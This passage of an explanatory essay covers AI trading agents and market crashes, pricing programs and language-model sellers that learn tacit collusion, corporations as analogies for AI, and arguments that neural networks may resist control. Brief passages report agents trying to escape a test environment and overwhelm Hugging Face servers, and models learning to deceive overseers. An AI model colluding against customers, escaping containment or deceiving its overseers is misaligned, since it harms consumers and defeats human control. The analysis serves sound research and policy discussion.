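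These are mostly warnings about the future. Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations to find out which features make agents herd, and it rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

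Conditions favoured the 2010 pause because hardly anyone was trying to anticipate it. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days. The second time, prices fell from the 5% limit to the 7% limit within about two minutes of trading resuming. Fear of being locked in probably contributed to the fall, although Chinese shares were falling anyway. Regulators suspended the system that night.

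AI agents could be better than people at leaving a market before a trading halt. The rules for halts are public, so a capable model can work out when to leave, and many copies of that model may choose the same moment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raises the possibility that models could also learn that market stress brings them profits and act to make it more likely. Regulators could make a halt harder to anticipate by varying its threshold at random, but this would also increase uncertainty for honest traders.

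If AI agents supply most of the buy orders, a kill switch that turns off only the agents would remove the buyers, which is roughly what firms' private limits did to the stock market in 2010. Stopping all trading at once would be safer, but it helps only if the problem is a temporary shortage of buyers. A five-second pause would probably not have stopped the bubbles in the forecasting experiments, since the agents would presumably still have expected prices to rise when trading resumed.

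In 2010, one company also controlled the only exchange where the E-mini traded. Shares trade on many exchanges, so the SEC had to impose a common rule for them, and CME Group (2010) called for uniform procedures across all markets. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues uses the flash crash as a warning about AI agents in general. But agents that buy goods, move savings and negotiate contracts have no shared exchange and often no shared regulator, so it would be harder to impose the equivalent of a trading pause on them.

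Bank runs are an example. Barr also warned that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. If one bank stops withdrawals, depositors at other banks may fear that theirs is next. In 1933 President Roosevelt ended a wave of American bank runs by closing every bank in the country for about a week and letting them reopen only once the government judged them sound. He had legal authority over all the banks, and the government used the time to inspect them.

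Regulators would also need records of what the agents did. The CFTC assembled its data on the E-mini within a few weeks, because all the trading took place on one exchange. For shares, the SEC needed three months to combine the exchanges' records, and even then it analyzed the trading mostly minute by minute. To reconstruct a crash among AI agents, regulators would need logging set up beforehand to record which model each agent used and what information it had when it acted.

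## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can also do harm when prices settle too high and stay there, which is much harder to notice than the flash crash, which lasted minutes. In simulations, sellers' programs have learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, as a cartel would, although nobody told them to and they could not communicate.

When sellers keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Showing it requires evidence both that prices are high and that a seller would lose by undercutting the others, usually because they would respond by cutting their own prices.

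### Q-learning

Q-learning is a method from 1989 by which a program finds good actions through trial and error. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates the profit that will follow from that action, now and later, with later profits counting for less. After each action, the program adjusts one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

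Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for that situation. The discount factor δ is the weight on the future, and the learning rate α determines how far the entry moves. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 600, the profit is 32 and the best entry for the new situation is 640. The new entry is

0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 640) = 606.

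The program usually takes the action with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks one at random, since otherwise it might never find a better one. It does this less and less often.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of these programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each program could set any of 15 prices. The situation consisted of the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices for each, 3,375 numbers in a program's table. The programs had no information about their customers and handled the rival's last price like any other fact about the situation.

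To compare profits across markets, Calvano and colleagues used

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is each firm's profit if both act as a single monopolist. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In their main market, with 100 potential customers, π_N is 22.29 and π_M is 33.75. If each program earns 32, then

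Δ = (32 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) = 0.85.

This is the average in their main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

### What happens after a price cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers waited until both had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let it choose freely again. The other program cut its price in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

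For example, suppose both programs charge 1.78 for a product that costs 1 to make, and each earns about 32.3 per period. By the demand formula, if one program cut its price to 1.60, its profit would rise to about 35.5. The rival then cuts its price to about 1.54, the first program ends up near that price too, and each earns only about 25. The first program gains 3.2 in one period and loses more than twice as much in the next, with further losses until prices recover. The forced cut was unprofitable overall in over 95% of cases.

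Economists call the response a punishment, but the programs have no concept of punishment. Whenever a program tries a low price, the rival's next price tends to be low as well, so the entries for price cuts fall in the program's table. The same happens in the rival's table. The result looks like a deal backed by a threat, but it comes only from two tables of numbers and the rule for updating them.

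The programs consistently learned to return to high prices after a price war, rather than respond with the harshest possible war or one that lasts forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments would keep setting off such a war, and the programs would get stuck in it.

### Is it strategy or poor learning?

Two programs might also charge high prices because neither has discovered that it could earn more by undercutting the other. A firm would probably replace such a program once it noticed the lost profit. In an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Collusion cannot explain that, because a program without memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut.

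Calvano and colleagues ran the same check. When they lowered the weight on the future to 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could come from the limited choice of prices alone. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. So the programs could learn to compete, and high prices appeared when punishment was possible. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program's behaviour was the best possible response to the other's, and in the rest it was usually close.

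This answers the objection for these programs, but not for learning programs in general. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other kinds in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include a method called UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum, even though either could have earned much more by undercutting, so this does look like poor learning. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ above 0.77 for Q-learning with identical products. The price here depends heavily on which program the sellers use, unlike in the double auctions described earlier, where the trading rules made even random traders efficient.

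The more practical objection is that Q-learning is slow. With moderate experimentation, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need eight years, during which its costs, customers and rivals would all change.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train programs in a simulation before using them. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs that had not trained together. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a program had learned worked only with the program it had trained with. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore helps, but it would not let separately trained programs collude from the first day.

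In financial markets, programs can interact millions of times in days or even hours. In a 2024 study, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that speculators who use Q-learning to trade can sustain profits above the competitive level. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, raised a similar concern and pointed to evidence that machines cooperate in high-frequency trading. Speculators usually have less power over prices than shops do, but even a small effect could be worth a lot of money.

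### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. In a summary of the study, two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe four signs of adoption, including more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two signs changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

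Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would. They used this share because a head office may push its stations to adopt for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one of them.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it, and did not rise if only some did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

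It is less clear how the software weakened competition. Once all the stations in a market had adopted it, they matched a rival's price cuts faster but did not follow increases any faster. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which fits programs that gradually learn to collude. But price-matching can discourage cuts without any learning, since a station gains little from a cut that its rival matches within minutes. Several stations may also have bought the same software, and the researchers could not observe which product each used. The study is good evidence that pricing software raised margins where all competitors used it, but weaker evidence that the software had learned the kind of strategy seen in the simulations.

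The market has changed since then. Germany's competition authority reported that petrol stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day in early 2024 (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). Since April 2026, they have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon. According to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre in the first weeks of the rule. One possible reason is that cutting prices has become riskier, because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until noon the next day.

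### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues, but for 300 periods instead of 850,000. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

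Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on profits. Both versions included an instruction to explore different strategies. When the prompt also included a reminder not to do anything that undermines profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level. When it instead included a reminder that a firm charging less than its competitor usually sells more, profit averaged 28.6, a Δ of about 0.55. The second reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first prompt also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more.

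Agents with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. A model's writing does not always explain its actions, so Fish and colleagues tested the connection. They reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The written plans therefore affect prices modestly, although the researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes.

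Telling agents that earlier profits are better than later ones made almost no difference to prices, although it should make collusion harder because the punishment for cutting prices comes later. The agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. The average profit was 27.19, so

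Δ = (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43.

The newer model still colluded, but less than GPT-4 had. Greater ability does not simply bring higher prices.

Both firms in these experiments usually run the same model with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers that differed from each other, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one prioritised immediate profit.

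| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Adding sellers eventually restored competition, although three agents raised prices more than two did. A market with many sellers and a variety of pricing software may therefore be fairly safe from collusion. A town with two petrol stations that buy their pricing software from the same supplier is closer to the case in the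 first row of the table.

Prices also depend on what information a firm gives the model and how often the model sets prices. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rival's full price history and set a price every period. Agents that received a summary and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When the researchers mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both agents could keep them above cost.

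A firm also has some incentive to choose the more competitive prompt. When Fish and colleagues had agents with their two different prompts compete, the agent told about undercutting earned more than its rival. If firms notice this and switch, prices should fall somewhat. But two agents with that prompt still charged more than the competitive price, so switching would not bring prices all the way down to that level.

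### Cartel law without an agreement

Competition authorities usually look for communication between firms, such as a meeting or an email in which rivals agree on a price. Clark and Ershov write that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, even if the result is tacit collusion. The firm may not know what its software has learned, so there may also be no intent to prove.

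This approach was reasonable for people. A high price can have innocent causes, and nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. Tacit collusion also seemed rare, since early laboratory experiments often found it with two human sellers but almost never with four or more. Among Q-learning programs, Δ was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that the law should target the pricing rule itself. Authorities could run a firm's program in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and see how the program responds, which they cannot do with a manager. However, an honest competitor also matches a rival's price cut, so a test would have to look at what the program does next and whether it gives up profit to discourage further cuts. Even then, Calvano and colleagues point out that a rival's cut may reflect lower costs, and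 they had not tested how their programs would respond to changes in costs.

Language models are harder to test because the same model can set different prices when a few words of its prompt change. Asking the model how it would behave does not help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover the whole set-up, including the prompt, the model, the data the agent receives and how often it acts.

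Existing law covers more conduct when firms share a supplier. American tenants have sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, claiming that it allowed landlords to coordinate. The US Justice Department also sued over the sharing of information through the software. Keppo and colleagues' results give that approach some support, since prices fell when one agent had less data. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was telling firms to understand their software, but his warning does not make tacit collusion illegal.

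*Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) explains that Germany's competition authority can also impose remedies after an inquiry finds that competition in a sector is deficient, from requiring access to data to splitting up companies. Because this power depends on the state of the market, it could in principle be used against high prices that companies set without any agreement.

### What more capable agents change

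The simulations show that programs can jointly harm customers without much intelligence. A table of a few thousand numbers is enough if the programs remember past prices, give weight to future profits and meet the same rivals repeatedly. AI agents that set prices for competing firms will often meet these conditions. The comparison does not apply to a single model, which has no rival sellers inside it.

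More capable agents mainly change how fast pricing programs can learn to keep prices high and what forms this can take. Language models reached high prices within 300 periods, and a firm can use one without training it first. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeatedly refining a shared prompt can make collusion between two agents stable. Firms might arrive at such a prompt by accident while trying only to increase profits in a simulation.

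Agents can also avoid competing on price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at the customer's expense. A regulator who watched only for similar prices could miss both practices.

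Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, but agents in real markets may also have email. In a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, language models that could communicate with each other did so to collude. Such collusion may harm customers more, but it is easier to prosecute because messages between rivals about prices are the kind of evidence that cartel investigators already look for.

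## Corporations, bureaucracies and markets as precedents for AI

Corporations are a popular comparison for AI. People have lived with large companies, government offices and markets for centuries, but writers draw very different lessons from that long record. Some argue that AI models, like markets, organise human knowledge and have no aims of their own. Others argue that corporations are already the runaway machines that people fear AI will become. Many of those who worry about superintelligence reply that corporations are too slow, too divided and too dependent on people to be much of a guide to it.

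### How a price summarises the world

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model lets people use information that others have accumulated, as a library does, and also reorganises it, as markets and bureaucracies do. They reject the idea that large models are intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers.

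Their account of markets comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people can learn from prices what they need to know about an economy that none of them understands. In 1945 Hayek gave the example of tin. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 120 − p tonnes and mines supply p tonnes. The price settles at 60, where the two amounts are equal. If a mine closes and supply falls to p − 20, the price rises to 70. If someone instead finds a new use for tin and demand rises to 140 − p, the price also rises to 70. A manufacturer of tin cans should use less tin in both cases, and doesn't need to know what happened. But people buy 50 tonnes in the first case and 70 in the second, and nobody can tell from the price alone which case has occurred.

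In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call this kind of summary a coarse-graining. It keeps a few features of a complicated situation and discards the rest, so that people can act on it. Examples include election results, unemployment figures, and the weekly averages that weather forecasters use when they can no longer predict daily detail. Macaques use coarse-grainings too, when they signal submission to stronger members of their troop. These signals give every monkey a rough guide to who would win a fight, so none has to remember every past encounter.

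A language model is a coarse-graining of text. In training, it learns to estimate

Pr(next word | the words so far)

from far more text than it could store word for word, so it keeps common patterns and loses many details. Farrell and colleagues therefore expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones.

The comparison works less well for correcting errors. If a price is too high, sellers left with unsold goods soon lower it. A wrong answer from a language model does not by itself change the model, and the largest models are so expensive to train that developers update them infrequently.

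### AI agents and open mathematical problems

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, made the case more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He wrote that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, do not reason or plan, and lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. In his view, telling a model to act as an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, and worrying that it might become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue running wild.

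This is hard to defend in late 2026, because AI agents now work on a task for long stretches, running programs, reading the error messages and trying another approach when one fails. An agent that keeps rewriting a program until it passes its tests is at least as goal-directed as a thermostat, however it works inside. Shalizi may still be right that each step is a sample of likely text, but a chess program plays to win even though it only does arithmetic.

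Shalizi's description also fits only part of the training. Models first learn to reproduce the patterns in human text, but developers then reward them for things like solving problems and completing tasks. This makes successful actions more likely, even if they are rare in the original text. He acknowledges in a footnote that training can deliberately move a model away from the text it started with, and thinks the possibilities are huge.

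Mathematics is an even clearer test, because nobody can look up the answer to an open problem. Avigad reported in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (March 2026) that AI could prove research-level theorems. By September, it had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026). Shalizi wrote in 2025 that markets and bureaucracies accomplish things beyond any individual mind, but that if large models did too, he had no idea what those things might be. The solutions to these mathematical problems seem to be one example.

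These results are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot reason or plan, but weaker evidence against the claim that they have no intentions, because a system can solve a problem that a person gives it without choosing a problem of its own.

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) change their comparison, likening AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great. They acknowledge that agents solve major open problems in mathematics and break into other people's websites. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) summarizes the new comparison by likening AI to an epic that has grown to include huge amounts of practical knowledge and can act out its own story in the world. Farrell still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making, but also rejects the view that it merely parrots what people have said.

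This concession is much bigger than it may seem, because a card catalogue cannot act anything out. Shalizi and Farrell mention OpenAI agents that tried to escape a closed test environment and overwhelm the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether the people running those servers call the attacker an agent or a story, they need to know what it will do next and how to stop it.

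In their 2025 paper, Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day form new beliefs and goals as people do, though they thought all existing systems were very far from it. They also wrote that "scaling", or using more data and computing power, would not turn large models into agents. That may be literally true, since developers also added tools and new kinds of training. But the agents of 2026 are built around large models, so the paper's sharp distinction between the two has not lasted.

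### Effects on offices and governments

Much of what Farrell and Shalizi say about society does not depend on whether models are agents. For example, they say that summaries create winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. If the top grade required a quality score of 60, a warehouse owner could buy a load that scored 50 at the lower price, mix it with one that scored 80, and sell both at the higher price, because the mixture would average 65. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical system was cheating them.

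People who lose out because of an AI model's decisions may find it even harder to explain why. The farmers could at least read the definition of each grade, but nobody can fully describe what a language model ignores.

People also have a reason to manipulate summaries. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and some officials responded by manipulating the statistics. If the leaders asked a language model to assess the officials' reports, the officials could learn to write what the model would rate highly. False figures can be disastrous. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

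Farrell and Shalizi also expect AI to handle unusual cases badly. An official who meets a case that the rules don't cover can use it to rethink what the rules are for, while software may confidently apply the pattern it has learned. Similarly, a model that summarises thousands of public comments can identify the common complaints but may miss the one comment that describes a problem nobody had thought of.

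The progress in mathematics weakens this argument, since models can clearly solve some new problems. But a mathematician or a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and keep one that works. There is usually no such check on whether a benefits office treated an unusual family fairly. Success in mathematics is therefore not strong evidence that AI would handle such cases well.

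Their last objection is to the idea that AI could replace bureaucracy by finding the best decision. During the Great Depression, the American agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation can show how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. This is a good reason to think AI will not remove politics from government, but it doesn't show that AI would make such choices worse than officials do, because officials have no formula for them either.

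### Corporations as "slow AIs"

The science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross both argued in December 2017 that people who feared a runaway AI should look at corporations. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this but never ask whether it was a good idea, then realised that corporations behave in much the same way. The people who run them can ask, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

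Chiang thinks technology billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because this is how they run their own companies. He is more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Companies may exist for purposes as different as making electric cars and brewing beer, but they all fail without revenue, so they all pursue it, sometimes by influencing the law.

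Governments try to restrain corporations, but Stross describes two ways this fails. Regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and they may go on serving its interests. Rules can also arrive too late. By the time European websites had to warn visitors about cookies in 2011, companies already had other ways to track people.

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems with a drive to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "purpose" and "agenda" made them sound too human.

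The usual reply is that a resemblance to corporations does not make AI safe or unlikely. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. Some executives' fear of AI could be justified even if Chiang is right about why they have it.

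Stross's argument is better because it identifies a cause. Companies pursue revenue because those that earn too little disappear. Similarly, developers withdraw AI models that customers don't want. But this favours models that are useful to customers, not ones that gather money or power for themselves. Stross also reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, so even if corporations are runaway machines, their competitors are fairly good at stopping them.

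### What a superintelligence could do that a corporation cannot

Critics of the comparison accept that corporations can do things that no individual can. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster, combining many minds and thinking better. Companies are good at combining minds. Thousands of people can design a smartphone together because each can work on a small part. But no number of people can program an operating system in a minute.

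Adding people speeds up only the work they can share. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and 10 of those weeks consist of steps that must follow one another. With N people, it takes at least

10 + 90/N weeks.

If a project would take one person 100 weeks, including 10 weeks of work that can't be divided, 90 people could finish it in 11 weeks, but no number of people could finish it in less than 10. A machine that worked a hundred times faster than a person would need one week. Companies' slowness also makes them easier to control, because governments can sometimes catch up with them. In the flash crash, no person could have stepped in during the last half-second before trading paused.

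Some tasks are hard to divide. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against a crowd from around the world, which voted on its moves. A company that needs to win at chess can hire the best player available, but it can't combine a thousand good players into one who is far better than the best. AISafety.info similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

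A group can ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one, but the benefits shrink quickly. Suppose that people's ideas score 100 on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The expected score of the best of n independent ideas is then at most

100 + 10√(2 ln n).

The best idea scores about 125 on average in a group of a hundred people, 132 in a group of a thousand and 149 in a group of a million, if each person contributes one idea. A mind whose ordinary ideas scored 150 would therefore do slightly better with one idea than a million people would with a million.

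The group also has to recognise the best idea. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to an expert commentator. A committee of human players would probably have rejected it.

A reader of AISafety.info objects that people could achieve much more if somebody organised them cleverly enough. An experiment from 1956, which Shalizi retells, supports this in principle. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived, so they gave cards with instructions to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program, and together they proved the theorems.

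In theory, people could run a modern AI model in the same way. But suppose the model needs 100 billion multiplications for each word, and a person takes ten seconds over each multiplication. Even with perfect organisation, a million people working without a break would need about 12 days to produce a single word.

Companies and AI systems also differ in how far they could improve themselves. A company can train its staff and change its procedures, but it can't redesign its employees' brains. Few companies have even tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be late. An AI system that could do AI research might improve the methods that produce its own intelligence. How much this matters depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. AI Impacts points out that technology already helps people improve technology, so a feedback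 loop doesn't by itself show that progress will be explosive.

The ability to copy AI models may matter sooner. A company that wants a second brilliant engineer has to find one, while a developer with enough computing power can run another copy of a model. AI Impacts argues against expecting an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to match a whole society, because the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. But a hundred thousand copies of that AI might match a society, if a developer had the computing power to run them.

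The critics' further claim that the copies would cooperate perfectly is less certain. Copies of one model pushed prices up together in the pricing experiments, but in the forecasting experiments they caused bubbles that none of them needed to intend. Identical agents do not necessarily share a plan, especially if they work for different owners.

The people in a company rarely all want the same thing. An executive may refuse to break the law for fear of prison, even if the company would profit, and some employees care more about a quiet life than about the share price. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a board of directors would also not knowingly turn its own members into paperclips. But such restraints protect people inside a company better than people outside it. Tobacco companies, for example, caused enormous harm without requiring their executives to harm themselves.

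Every company has to deal with rivals, customers and governments that are about as intelligent as it is and often more powerful. An executive who had a competitor killed would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to shareholders. An AI that was far ahead of everyone else might not need to fear punishment or keep its trading partners happy. If several AI systems had similar abilities, though, people could use some of them to watch the others, and the comparison with companies would be more accurate.

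### Does the record of corporations make AI catastrophe less likely?

In AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, Katja Grace uses corporations to question the usual argument for expecting an AI catastrophe. The argument is that advanced AI systems will probably have goals, that these goals will conflict badly with human interests, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" at each step. Corporations have goals, maximising revenue is not what humanity wants overall, and corporations can do far more than any individual. The argument then seems to imply that corporations will destroy humanity, which hardly anyone believes.

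The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, are not intelligent enough, or do not pursue their goals consistently enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include these differences as premises, which seems right. Anyone arguing that AI is more dangerous than a corporation has to rely on differences such as speed, copying and unity of purpose, and defend each one. Software is already fast and can already be copied. It is much less certain that AI systems will share one purpose, or that one of them will get far ahead of its rivals.

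Another reply is that Grace chose the wrong organisations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and that the most powerful organisations should pose the largest risks. The record of governments is less reassuring than that of companies, as they have caused famines and fought world wars, and some have enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. They have not caused human extinction, but they are poor evidence that powerful organisations with bad goals are fairly harmless.

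Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. The record of corporations supports her view only as long as companies need people to carry out their orders, because people can refuse. A company or government that replaced those people with AI might drift away from human interests, whatever its past record.

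## A single neural network as a complex system

A neural network is made of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, unlike a company, whose parts are people who can refuse an order. Some researchers still expect a single network to be hard to control for the same reasons as a city or a market, and to acquire goals that nobody gave it. Experiments with AI traders and pricing programs cannot settle this, because the claim concerns what happens inside one model.

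### How training changes a network

Each unit in a network multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The basic rule for each weight w is

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as w rises, and η sets the size of the step.

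A network with one weight, w, might predict wx from an input x. If x is 2, w is 3 and the correct answer is 10, it predicts 6. With a loss of (wx − 10)², the slope with respect to w is 2(wx − 10)x, or −16. If the learning rate η is 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 3.8, and the prediction improves to 7.6. A language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them all together. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or rewarding it for good results.

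Nobody decides what any one weight should do. Each adjustment depends only on the signals at the two ends of one connection, yet together the adjustments reduce the loss. Bees cool a hive in a similar way, each reacting separately to the heat.

A neural network in training can reasonably be called a complex adaptive system. However, developers usually freeze the weights before releasing a model, so the released model is still complex but no longer adaptive.

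### The argument that networks will resist control

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that ordinary engineering methods would not be enough to make neural networks safe. He compared networks to systems in which simple attempts at control backfire. For example, a new road built to reduce congestion can attract enough drivers to make traffic worse, and a predator brought into a park to eat an invasive species can eat native species too.

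Steinhardt attributed this to emergence and feedback loops, and thought neural networks have both. Large networks show behaviour that smaller ones lack. A network also often learns several copies of the same function, so removing one copy may change little.

Steinhardt also expected complex systems to develop goals. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest even though each ant follows simple rules. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society behaved as if it aimed for each infected person to infect about one other, because people took fewer precautions when cases fell and more when they rose. Steinhardt thought the most common such goals are self-preservation and growth, as in companies and bureaucracies. He accepted that neural networks did not yet commonly resist change or form their own goals, but expected them to.

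Dan Hendrycks, a former doctoral student in Steinhardt's laboratory, and Thomas Woodside had made much of this case in 2022. They relied on maxims from a half-joking 1975 book by the paediatrician John Gall. According to Gall, systems develop their own goals as soon as they exist, and people usually can't tell from a system's structure how it will fail. These maxims are good prompts for thinking about AI, but Gall had not tested them on anything like a neural network.

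The safety advice that Steinhardt drew from the comparison was more specific:

- Start with strong oversight. If overseers are weak at first and improve gradually, a model may learn to deceive them a little better each time, much as low doses of antibiotics breed resistant bacteria.
- Train for safe behaviour from the beginning, instead of trying to repair an unsafe model with fine-tuning.
- Postpone training a model to use tools and act in the outside world.
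- Use a variety of models, so that some can stop others from doing harm.
- Avoid feedback loops that quickly increase a model's abilities or change its goals.
- Train models to have limited aims.
- Consider not building some systems at all.

Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted researchers to spread their effort over many approaches and to improve the safety culture of AI laboratories.

### Objections

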